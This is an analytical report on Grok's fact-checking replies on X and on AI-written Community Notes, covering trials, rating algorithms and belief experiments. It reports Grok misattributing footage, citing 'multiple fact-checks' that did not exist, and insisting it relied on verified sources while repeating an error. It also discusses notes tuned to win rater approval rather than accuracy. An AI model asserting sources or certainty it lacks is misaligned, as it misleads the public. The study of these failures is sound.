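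The 130,000 posts show what people asked about, but DFRLab didn't score them for accuracy. Its evidence on errors comes from a few viral posts that it examined more closely. One, an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged users to check with Grok. Grok contradicted him, but users kept asking. They tagged it 353 times under the video, and it replied 312 times.

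Grok's replies varied widely, sometimes within the same minute. They called the video fake, confirmed it, or placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some attributed the damage to a Houthi missile that hit Ben Gurion on 4 May. Grok also reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the picture, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

Before a Community Note appeared under the fake video, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and 34% confirmed damage at some airport. Grok began citing the note within a minute of its first known appearance and cited it 67 times. Its replies became more accurate, although a few still called the footage real.

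Most posts have no such note when users ask about them. Of the 29,294 questioned posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 968 had a visible note when they collected the data. Only 55 of those notes had appeared before the first sampled request about the post, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that request. Grok can therefore use a visible note mainly when answering people who ask later.

Grok was more consistent about a written claim. On 13 June, a user posted that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel, a claim the same user had posted earlier as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab read more than 170 of Grok's replies, and in every one Grok said it could not verify the claim. A search for reports that Qaani was an Israeli agent would turn up little, whereas a search for strikes on Israel turned up plenty of real news.

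### Why footage is hard for a text search

A second fake video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after a supposed Iranian strike. Grok repeatedly said the video appeared to be real, relying on accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports confirmed that Iran had struck Israel, but not that the video showed the attack.

A model asked about a video can search for the caption or for its own description of the scene. Both searches mostly return text about the event named in the caption. If that event happened, the model may treat the reports as confirmation, even though it would find the same reports if the footage were years old, from another country or computer-generated. A fact-checker would start by looking for earlier copies of the footage, usually with a reverse image search.

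The Indian fact-checking site Alt News documented a mistake by Grok during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Users asked Grok about a video that supposedly showed the Pakistani port of Karachi after an Indian attack. Grok said it likely showed the aftermath of Indian missile strikes, which matched news reports of fires and casualties. The video was from Philadelphia, where a plane had crashed in February. Grok had noticed a "DUNKIN" sign, a good clue that the footage was American, but mentioned it only as a reason for caution.

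After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, a fake video showed Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, cancelling all Pakistani visas. Grok called it authentic because the image matched a speech Albanese had given at a festival in August. The match did not show that the video was authentic, because someone making a fake would use a real speech as source material.

Grok can also reject genuine pictures. In August 2025 it misidentified an AFP photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza City, as one of a child in Yemen in 2018. RTÉ reports that some people then accused a French lawmaker who had shared the photograph of spreading disinformation. When challenged, Grok replied that it relied on verified sources, and it repeated the error the next day.

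It is unclear how common such mistakes are in everyday use. In Wack and Warren's sample, 5% of the answered requests were mainly about whether an image or video was authentic, and 89.8% were about whether a claim was true. The agreement rates therefore provide little evidence about footage. The 5% may be too low, though, since someone who asks "is this true?" under a captioned video is often asking about both the caption and the video's authenticity.

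### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the volume and reach of manipulated content as far greater than in earlier conflicts. X pays users according to the views and interactions their posts get, which gave them an incentive to post such content. Early in the war, X announced that anyone who posted AI-generated footage of the conflict without saying so would lose these payments for 90 days.

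Mentions of Grok rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on the first day of the war, according to data that RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, exported from a monitoring tool. On 5 March Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged users to fact-check any post with Grok. Three days later, an account shared a video of a burning building and attributed the fire to an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Grok's reply confirmed this and cited reports of missile debris, but the fire was at Glasgow Central station. A later reply from Grok identified it as a fire in Tel Aviv in 2024, which was also wrong.

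Another video showed rows of flames along a boulevard in Tehran, where oil had caught fire in drainage canals after Israeli strikes. The video was real, but Grok identified it as footage of a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles motorway. Users attached notes to its reply and posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, publicly told Grok to revise its view based on the Community Note. Grok replied that it had rechecked BBC, Al Jazeera and AP coverage of the strikes, and that no verified report described burning oil in the sewers like that in the video.

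In the Glasgow case, Grok treated reports of a similar event as proof that the video was real, and in the Tehran case it treated the lack of a report about the exact scene as proof that the video was false. Treating missing reports as disproof is especially risky in a war, when people often film a scene before reporters reach it.

Grok also misidentified footage of a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 160 people. It placed the scene in Kabul in 2021, after an Islamic State attack. Some X users were claiming at the time that the Minab strike had never happened, and RTÉ suggests that this shaped Grok's answer. That is plausible, since Grok by its own account searches posts on X, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

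RTÉ also blames Grok's maker, xAI, for instructing it to distrust the mainstream media, but this explains the errors less well. Mantzarlis found from his tracker of Grok's most requested checks that it still relies on sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters. Its answer about Tehran named three established news organisations but wrongly matched their reports to the picture.

Users can sometimes correct Grok with better evidence. When it placed a video of a car ramming a scooter in the wrong Indian state, an Alt News journalist replied with a statement about the incident from the police in Jammu, and Grok corrected its answer. In the Tehran case, however, Grok did not change its answer despite having a note and a comparison video.

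### Posts staged to provoke Grok

Some requests aren't attempts to find out anything. Wack and Warren had Claude judge whether each request in their sample was sincere, and it coded 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Users sometimes tag Grok just to mock the person who posted. The man who posted the fake airport video invited people to check it with Grok so that it would seem credible.

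Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (2026) describes a self-described parody account of a fictional rabbi that posts invented screenshots of New York Post articles and requests a fact-check by tagging Grok with a phrase such as "yes or no". One screenshot from 26 September 2026 has a headline about terrorists slashing a Jewish teacher with knives, and the caption says the teacher was caught faking the attack. The photograph of a man in a hospital bed comes from a 2016 magazine article about kidney donation.

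A yes-or-no reply can't adequately fact-check such a post. "No" could mean that the headline is false, which seems to support the caption, or that the caption is false, which seems to support the headline. Readers wouldn't learn from a "yes" or a "no" that the New York Post never published the article or that the photograph shows something else. Another post asked Grok to start with the religious background of the man in the picture, so the aim was to get a public statement about his religion, whatever Grok concluded about the headline.

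Lead Stories used Google Lens, a reverse image search, to trace one of the pictures to an article in the Sydney Morning Herald, then searched the New York Post's site and found no such headline. A bot with the same tools could do this, but it would also have to ignore the instruction to answer yes or no. The fake screenshots all lack a byline, date and image credit, which a bot could check for.

Wack and Warren's search terms would miss a post that says only "@grok yes or no", so these records don't show how often people make this kind of insincere request. Removing the insincere requests they did catch raised the share of posts judged true from 51.4% to 53.2%.

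### Which versions of Grok these records cover

PolitiFact reports that Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The studies by DFRLab and by Bobek and colleagues therefore cover Grok 3, and the 1.67 million requests span both versions. Wack and Warren's requests date from well after the change, as do RTÉ's examples from the 2026 war.

Newer versions of Grok did well on the same-day BBC questions and on claims from Community Notes, but badly in Forum AI's audit of longer answers. None of these three tests measured how well Grok identifies footage. Full Fact's 2026 trial included images, and most of the models it tested mistook an AI-generated image of a damaged cabin window on a Ryanair flight for a real photo.

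## AI-written Community Notes: a field trial and the platform's records

Nobody checks Grok's replies to users before they appear, but an AI-written Community Note is visible only to the programme's contributors until human raters approve it. X has allowed AI note writers since September 2025 and publishes every note and rating, so researchers can compare how the same volunteers rate notes written by models and by people.

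### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple average would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. The bridging algorithm instead treats each rating as a sum:

Rating ≈ average of all ratings + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The software looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. It infers a rater's leaning from past ratings, not from questions about politics. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that the inferred leanings closely match left and right. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of that support and the note's score stays low. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, give 0.4 as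 the threshold score for displaying a note.

Suppose two notes correct the false post about the Lindmouth leak. Left-wing raters have a leaning of −1 and right-wing raters +1, all raters are equally lenient, and the average rating across the programme is 0.3.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
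| All raters who find it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note's leaning | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's score | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Note A is more popular, but its leaning explains most of its support. The formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for a left-wing rater and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for a right-wing one, which matches the ratings. Only note B passes the threshold.

The algorithm also pulls every score toward zero, as though each note started with a few neutral ratings. If there were five of these, a number chosen only for illustration, note B's score after n ratings would be 0.5 × n ÷ (n + 5). That is 0.48 after 100 ratings but only 0.33 after ten, which is too low for display. A note that raters like can therefore stay hidden just because few of them have seen it. When Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues collected the data, 9.4% of the notes written since January 2024 had "helpful" status and 87.1% had no verdict yet.

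### Which posts AI writers receive

Human contributors can write a note on any post at any time, but AI note writers have to choose from lists that X compiles from users' signals. During Li and Bakker's trial, X listed a post only after enough users had flagged it as potentially misleading. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that by June 2026 X was also counting indirect signals, such as a user asking Grok whether the post was true. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok.

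The table shows the four lists that X kept that month. For each list, the last column gives the share of posts with a shown human-written note that were also on the list.

| List | Signal required | Posts per day | Median age of a post on the list | Coverage of human-noted posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests for a note | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24% |
| Large | Several requests, with a lower bar | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 53% |
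| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70% |
| XXL | One indirect signal | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73% |

A new AI writer can use only the small list, so it typically sees a post about ten hours after publication. Longer lists have newer posts, and a tenth of those on the XXL list are at most nine minutes old. However, X opens that list only to writers with a long record of notes that were shown to users, and most posts on it don't need a note.

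Users' requests also shape which subjects AI writers cover. *Request a Note* (2026), an analysis of 98,685 requested posts, reports that requesters emphasise political content, which human contributors tend to neglect.

To join, an AI writer submits 50 test notes. At least 95% must have links that load and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A small model also predicts whether each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. These checks don't test whether the linked page supports the note or whether the note is true.

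X then limits how much each AI writer may submit, using its hit rate:

Hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes with enough ratings to count

A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit the maximum of 500. An operator who wants to submit many notes therefore has to produce ones that raters like.

### An AI writer and human writers on the same posts

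Li and Bakker, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an AI note writer and ran it on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. For each flagged post, Grok-4-fast searched the web and X, and read the replies for signs that people were taking the post as a joke. Li and Bakker prompted it to find sources from the left, centre and right. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then used this evidence to decide whether to write a note and, if so, wrote it. Software checked each note's length, links and tone before submitting it.

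GPT-5-mini skipped 29.0% of the posts as probably not misleading and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts, and the other 783 had none. More than 42,000 contributors rated the notes, and X labels the AI-written ones as AI-generated.

The table gives the average share of ratings per note that were helpful or not helpful. "Somewhat helpful" ratings make up the rest.

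| Raters' leaning | Helpful, AI notes | Helpful, human notes | Not helpful, AI notes | Not helpful, human notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

Raters of every leaning preferred the AI notes, though the gap was about half as large on the right as on the left. These averages compare different groups of people rating different notes, and the advantage shrinks in closer comparisons. In Li and Bakker's main model, it is about ten percentage points for a centrist rater, and in a version that allows for differences between posts, it is about seven. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same mark in 71.0% of cases, preferred the AI note in 15.8% and preferred the human one in 13.2%. Many of these ties probably occurred because both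 notes made the same correction.

The advantage was also largest for health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and indistinguishable from zero for posts about AI-generated content. It was larger for text posts than for videos, which fits the errors that Grok and other chatbots made with footage. The system had no reverse image search.

### Why fewer AI notes appeared in public

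Although the AI notes were rated better, X displayed 13.07% of them and 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the algorithm keeps scores low for notes with few ratings.

They tested this explanation by comparing notes with similar exposure.

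| Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All notes in the trial | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The gap nearly disappears, which supports the explanation, although the one-hour comparison covers only 190 AI notes and 215 human ones. The two groups are roughly equal, without the clear lead that the ratings suggest.

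In their preferred test, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then reran the scoring algorithm. AI notes averaged a score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Only about eight ratings per note remained, so just 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have appeared, a difference that could be due to chance.

Arriving late may also have helped the AI notes by making more good sources available, since newsrooms and fact-checkers had had more time to publish. The AI writer cited Snopes in 3.9% of its notes, compared with 0.7% for people.

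### Correcting jokes and missing checkable claims

Raters can give reasons for their ratings. On posts with both kinds of note, they praised the sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings of AI notes and 51.2% of those of human notes. They called the note argumentative or biased in 15.4% of critical ratings of AI notes, against 22.3% for human notes. But they said the note was not needed in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. This often happened when the model had taken a joke, satire or a personal opinion literally, although it had been instructed not to write a note when unsure.

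AI-written notes can be accurate and still fail to address a post's point. In one example from R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a note correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

Li and Bakker also followed up on the posts their system had skipped. Of those it had judged not misleading, 38.6% later received a human-written note, and X displayed one on 7.8%. Of those it had skipped for lack of evidence, 45.1% received a human-written note, and X displayed one on 12.2%.

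The system seems to have been poor at recognising which claims nobody could check. Of the posts it skipped for lack of evidence, 12.2% got a human note that was shown. The rate was only slightly higher for the posts it did annotate, where people wrote 240 shown notes, so at most 15% of those posts got one. Some of the evidence may have appeared only later, in which case the model was right to abstain at the time. Limits in its tools could also explain the result, because people later annotated 94% of the skipped sports posts and 73% of those about AI-generated content, but only 33% of those about politics and elections.

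### Why the platform-wide figures favour AI

R Street, an American think tank that argues for limited regulation of technology, examined every note written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI notes and 8.9% of the roughly 392,000 human ones. Li and Bakker instead found a higher display rate for human notes, which was also 18.0%.

The main difference is that R Street counted all human notes, including the 17.6% that argue a post is not misleading, which X never displays and AI writers can't submit. Leaving those notes out would raise the human rate from 8.9% to at most about 11% (8.9 ÷ 0.824), so including them explains only a small part of the gap.

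The choice of posts matters more. People often write notes on cryptocurrency scams, often citing a scam-detection service, and on posts that few raters will ever see. AI writers receive posts that other users have already singled out. All the posts in Li and Bakker's trial had passed that filter, and X displayed human notes on them about twice as often as across the platform.

The trial's AI writer did worse than the people writing notes on the same posts. But 13.07% of its notes were shown, a higher rate than that of 84.7% of human writers on X, and of 78.4% of those who had written at least 30 notes.

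Screening also favours the AI accounts in R Street's data, because each had passed X's entry test and the quota keeps poor performers from writing much. The average human contributor faces no comparable limit. Two AI accounts did much worse than the average human writer, but together they wrote only 318 notes.

Li and Bakker's comparison is therefore more useful for judging whether AI or humans write the better note for a given post, while R Street's is more useful for judging how many shown notes X gets from each group. The case for AI is strong on the second question. R Street counted 304 ratings for every shown AI note and 908 for every shown human note, and the programme never has enough people doing the unpaid work of rating.

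R Street estimates that 6,193 more AI notes would appear if volunteers rated the 7,040 that had too few ratings. The estimate assumes that these notes would be rated helpful as often as notes that reached a verdict (88.8%). That assumption is optimistic because a verdict requires broad interest and some agreement across political lines, and the notes with too few ratings may be on less interesting or more divisive posts.

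### A few accounts write most of the visible notes

AI's share of the notes that the public sees grew quickly.

| Period | AI-written share of shown notes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 5–10%, from eight accounts | CJR |
| December 2025 | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | About 18% | Indicator |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight accounts | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 52%, from one operator | Miller and colleagues |

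SpaceXAI is the operator in the last row. Its Community Writer runs under several accounts and also wrote 41% of all proposed notes that month. In May, Indicator had described the people behind the AI accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Given the June figure, some of those eight accounts were probably the company's own.

Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number on X. Raters must approve each note, but the number also grows when AI accounts submit more notes, so it is weak evidence that people prefer them. In June, X displayed a note on about 9% of the roughly 38,700 posts that the Community Writer had annotated, half the rate R Street had measured for AI notes as a whole. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the Community Writer also deletes its own notes when early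 ratings are poor.

The Community Writer discards most posts before submitting any notes on them. In four weeks, the XXL list supplied about 683,000 posts, and a model that predicts which posts will end up with a displayed note kept 116,649 of them. Grok models drafted notes on 76,787, other filters let through notes on 8,981, and X displayed notes on 946. One of the filters compares a screenshot of the post's picture or video with a screenshot of the linked source. A note that calls footage old must link to a source containing exactly the same footage.

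If the system first looked at a post within 45 minutes of publication, it may also try again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested sources. If X hasn't displayed a note, the system considers a revised version one hour and three hours after publishing the original. Repeated attempts suit a developing story better than a single one, but Miller and colleagues don't report whether the revisions are more accurate.

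Community Notes already relied heavily on a small share of its contributors. Since 2024, the top 1% have written 36% of all notes rated helpful, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. But those were thousands of people with different interests. When one operator writes half the notes, its blind spots affect half the corrections. R Street warns that a few high-volume accounts could introduce a consistent slant. The bridging algorithm would catch a partisan slant in individual notes, but it can't detect bias in which posts an account chooses to correct.

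SpaceXAI also sets the entry test, quotas and lists for its competitors. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as those competitors. The company has published its code and prompts, so outsiders can inspect how it works, which they can't do for most other AI writers.

### Whether AI is replacing human writers

Grok and AI note writers could both draw people away from Community Notes. Grok gives users an answer without a note, and AI note writers compete with human writers for the same posts and raters.

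The evidence on Grok comes from a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which Indicator describes. They used data from the three months before Grok launched as a reply bot to project participation in Community Notes without it. In the three months after the launch, note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

Three months is a short period from which to infer a trend, and the programme had other problems. Gizmodo, citing NBC News, reports that the number of notes fell from 120,000 in January 2025 to 60,000 in May. Grok launched in March, in the middle of that period, but the change of US president may have made January unusually busy. New authors had also been leaving sooner for some time. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who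 started in the second half of 2024.

Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts people asked Grok about and the posts with Community Notes, and they see Grok as a complement to the notes. The small overlap is evidence against the idea that Grok answers the same questions as note writers, but it doesn't rule out that people who would once have requested or written a note now ask Grok instead.

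R Street found no sign that AI note writers were displacing human contributors. People wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month during the study, while the AI accounts' monthly total rose from 93 at the start to 8,109 by February. This is compatible with Zhou and Hou's findings because R Street's data begin after the 2025 decline, when volume was already near its new level, and end before AI accounts wrote half of the shown notes.

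The number of human notes that people see can also fall while the number written stays stable. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86.0% more notes a day in September 2026 than in September 2025, just before AI writers started. If the Community Writer's 52% share in June still held, everyone else's displayed notes were at most 0.48 × 1.86, or 89%, of the earlier total. Displayed notes by humans would then have fallen by at least 11%, and by more if other AI accounts contributed much.

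Many of those missing human notes may have become unnecessary. Of the posts with a shown note in June, 42% had only AI-written notes, and Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need to write another. Some contributors might have written a note if the AI had not written one first. Where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes, the Community Writer was first on 60% of posts, not counting notes it later deleted. Of the June posts with a shown note, 30% had no AI note. Miller and colleagues say human notes often do best on rapidly evolving topics, which are also the hardest for a model with live search.

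AI accounts could also drive people away by taking up raters' attention. They can write notes but not rate them, so every AI note adds to the volunteers' work, and people whose notes never appear may give up. To test that last step, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared first-time authors whose notes scored just above 0.4 with those whose notes scored just below, assuming the notes were about equally good. Having the note displayed raised the chance of writing another by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so an effect is plausible but not established.

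It is also becoming harder to tell who wrote a note. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. When a user requests one, Grok writes the first draft, and contributors then improve it through ratings and suggestions (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). Miller and colleagues exclude these notes from their figures.

### The No Kings note

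Raters control what X displays under a post, but not what contributors copy. In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video of large crowds in Boston at the No Kings protests against President Trump. An AI note writer with the platform-assigned name Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note falsely saying that the video was from 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that it showed the October protest.

X never displayed the note, but contributors could see it as a draft, and screenshots of it spread. CJR reports that Senator Ted Cruz published and later deleted a post based on the screenshots, and that people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. The bot eventually corrected itself, using a screenshot of its mistaken note.

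Thousands of X users asked Grok about the video, and for much of a week its replies wrongly dated the footage to 2017, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*. The replies cited the proposed note, an unapproved draft by another model, as evidence and mentioned "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist.

Grok can also influence human-written notes, 2.6% of which cited it in Li and Bakker's sample. If a note relies on Grok and Grok later cites that note, a reader sees two sources where there is only one. Grok could avoid some of this double counting by ignoring notes that X's records show haven't reached "helpful" status.

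The account Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote 1,143 notes between 1 September and mid-November 2025, 174 of which were rated helpful. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, ranks it above every other contributor, human or AI. Despite its good record with raters, it misdated a widely seen video. Deleting a note early, as the Community Writer now does, saves raters' time but doesn't remove screenshots people have already taken.

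### Helpful does not mean accurate

Neither the trial nor the platform's records measure whether the notes are true. Li and Bakker, R Street, and Miller and colleagues all measure quality by raters' approval, and none of them had fact-checkers verify a sample of the AI notes.

Raters sometimes judge accuracy by marking a note as incorrect. In Li and Bakker's matched posts, 24.0% of critical ratings on AI notes included this mark, compared with 22.6% on human notes, a difference that could be chance. So the AI notes' better ratings came from their sources and neutral tone, not from raters finding fewer mistakes. It isn't clear how many raters opened the links. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research that found raters are less likely to rate notes on claims that take more effort to research.

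In a 2025 paper, quoted in *Everything that could go wrong with X's new AI-written community notes*, X's researchers warned of a related problem, that models could produce "persuasive but inaccurate notes" which raters would then approve. The Community Writer makes this a practical concern. SpaceXAI trained one of its Grok models on notes that people had found helpful, trained another to predict whether raters will approve a draft, and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. If raters reward neutral wording and respectable links more reliably than they notice errors, each of these steps will favour notes that look right.

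The most reassuring evidence on accuracy comes from a study in which medical professionals reviewed 205 notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. But the study came out in 2024, before AI writers joined, and its subject has an unusually large body of published evidence. Approval also isn't always final, since Gizmodo reports that about one in four published notes later stop appearing under the post.

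Testing the AI notes directly would not be difficult, because X publishes them. Professional fact-checkers could review a random sample of shown and hidden notes without knowing who wrote them or how they were rated. They would need to judge each note twice, once on the evidence available when it was written and once on what emerged later, to separate careless notes from those that later events made wrong.

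## What a correction changes in belief and spread, and what delay costs

People who rate a Community Note have stopped to read it, but most people who see a post scroll past it, and many see it before any correction appears. Survey experiments measure whether a correction changes what these readers believe, and engagement records measure whether it slows the post's spread.

### Two experiments with different results

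Renault, Mosleh and Rand, who collected the 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity, also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 US participants. They showed participants fact-checks written by language models and tested how disclosing the model's name changed reactions. According to Rand, beliefs moved in the direction of the fact-check. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that the shift in accuracy was comparable to those in studies of professional fact-checking. Those studies used different participants and claims, so the comparison is approximate.

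An earlier experiment, led by the same researchers as the PolitiFact test, found no gain from ChatGPT's fact-checks. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw fact-checks written by people, a third saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check under every headline, and a fourth could click a button to reveal ChatGPT's check.

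ChatGPT recognised 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only 15% of the true ones. The table compares belief among people who had to see its checks with belief in the control group.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Headlines | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No clear change |
| True | Unsure | 13 | No clear change |
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.75 points |
| False | False | 18 | No clear change |
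| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.12 points |

The researchers scored readers on discernment, the share of true headlines they believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points. ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 0.9, so the real effect may be zero. The two harmful rows in the table account for most of the fall. Belief in four of the 20 true headlines fell by 12.75 points each, which lowered discernment by 2.6 points, and belief in two of the 20 false ones rose by 9.12 points each, which lowered it by another 0.9.

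ChatGPT's 90% accuracy on false headlines helped so little because even human fact-checks barely changed belief in them. Of the 18.1-point gain from human fact-checks, 15.6 points came from people believing more of the true headlines, and ChatGPT did badly on those. Its fact-checks had mixed effects on sharing. People were 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that it had confirmed, but also 9.8 points more willing to share false ones that it had rated as uncertain.

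The two experiments differ mainly in the model. ChatGPT 3.5 answered from memory and typically responded to a true headline by saying that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. The chatbots on X in 2025 could search. The experiments also measured different things, since movement toward a fact-check doesn't make beliefs more accurate if the fact-check is wrong. Readers in both experiments seem to have followed the model, at least when it gave them a reason to change their minds.

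### When a model with live search is wrong

A newer experiment tests this directly, because its chatbots made enough mistakes to measure. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss each one with a chatbot, and rate it again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 with live search and had to begin with a verdict of True, False or Unverifiable. In the first study (412 people), each participant used a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot. In the second (293 people), participants chose which one to use.

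| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it, so a bot that was right on half of them would have left average trust unchanged. Errors had somewhat less effect on false headlines, where a wrong "True" raised trust at most about half as much as a correct "False" lowered it.

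The bots correctly labelled 85% to 91% of the false headlines and 80% to 91% of the true ones, depending on the bot and the study. But every false headline came from a fact-checking site, as did 38% of the true ones, and the prompt told the bots to cite a fact-checker if possible. For many headlines, the bots could therefore find a published verdict by searching. The accuracy figures don't carry over to new claims, though the reactions to right and wrong verdicts might.

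He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a bot, so some of the change may come from people reconsidering on their own. In another experiment, *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who received a bot's personalised replies moved 0.35 points toward accuracy on the study's scale, and the control group moved 0.1. If the same proportion held in the headline study, roughly two thirds of the change would be due to the bot.

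None of these results shows how long a changed belief lasts. Rand reports that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the effect lasted more than two months. In those conversations, the model answered the specific evidence each person offered, a far stronger treatment than one reply under a post. Rand and colleagues cite a follow-up in which models were as effective at increasing belief in conspiracies as at reducing it.

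### Abstaining also changes beliefs

In a claim's first hours, the right answer is often that nobody can tell yet whether it is true. Both experiments suggest that readers don't treat this answer as neutral. In the 2024 experiment, belief in false headlines rose when ChatGPT was unsure about them. In the newer one, an answer of "Unverifiable" lowered trust in three of four cases, including true headlines in its first study.

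The wording probably explains part of the difference. ChatGPT 3.5 often began by saying that the event was possible, which sounds like mild support, while a reply that opens with "Unverifiable" sounds like a warning. If the post about the leak at Lindmouth had been true, a bot that correctly abstained at 1 p.m. might have made readers trust an accurate report less. A better reply might say what is confirmed, what is missing and who will have the missing information, but neither experiment tested such a reply.

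### Whose bot it is

When the researchers disclosed the bot's name, reactions to Grok depended on party but reactions to Perplexity did not. Rand says that trust in Grok is also highly polarised. Users on X have to tag the bot, so its name is always visible and the polarised result applies there.

He and colleagues found much weaker political effects, although their bots were openly partisan. The left-leaning bot searched outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, the right-leaning bot searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart, and coloured badges showed each source's leaning. People still followed bots from the other side. The main exception was in the first study, where people's trust in true headlines that clashed with their politics rose less when the bot also seemed politically distant.

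The difference may arise because Grok has a famous owner and a reputation, while the experimental bots were new to everyone. The type of bot may matter less than who chooses it. In the second study, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If people mostly consult a bot they already agree with, the users most likely to notice its errors won't be there to challenge them, even if everyone would respond similarly to both bots.

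Attitudes to AI corrections may also be changing. A 2020 study found that AI fact-checks made Republicans more likely to share false information, according to an article on the LSE USAPP blog (2025). The article argues that this needs testing again now that many people use generative AI.

### What a shown note does to reposts

The best estimate of the effect on spread comes from before AI writers joined Community Notes. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which users had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them.

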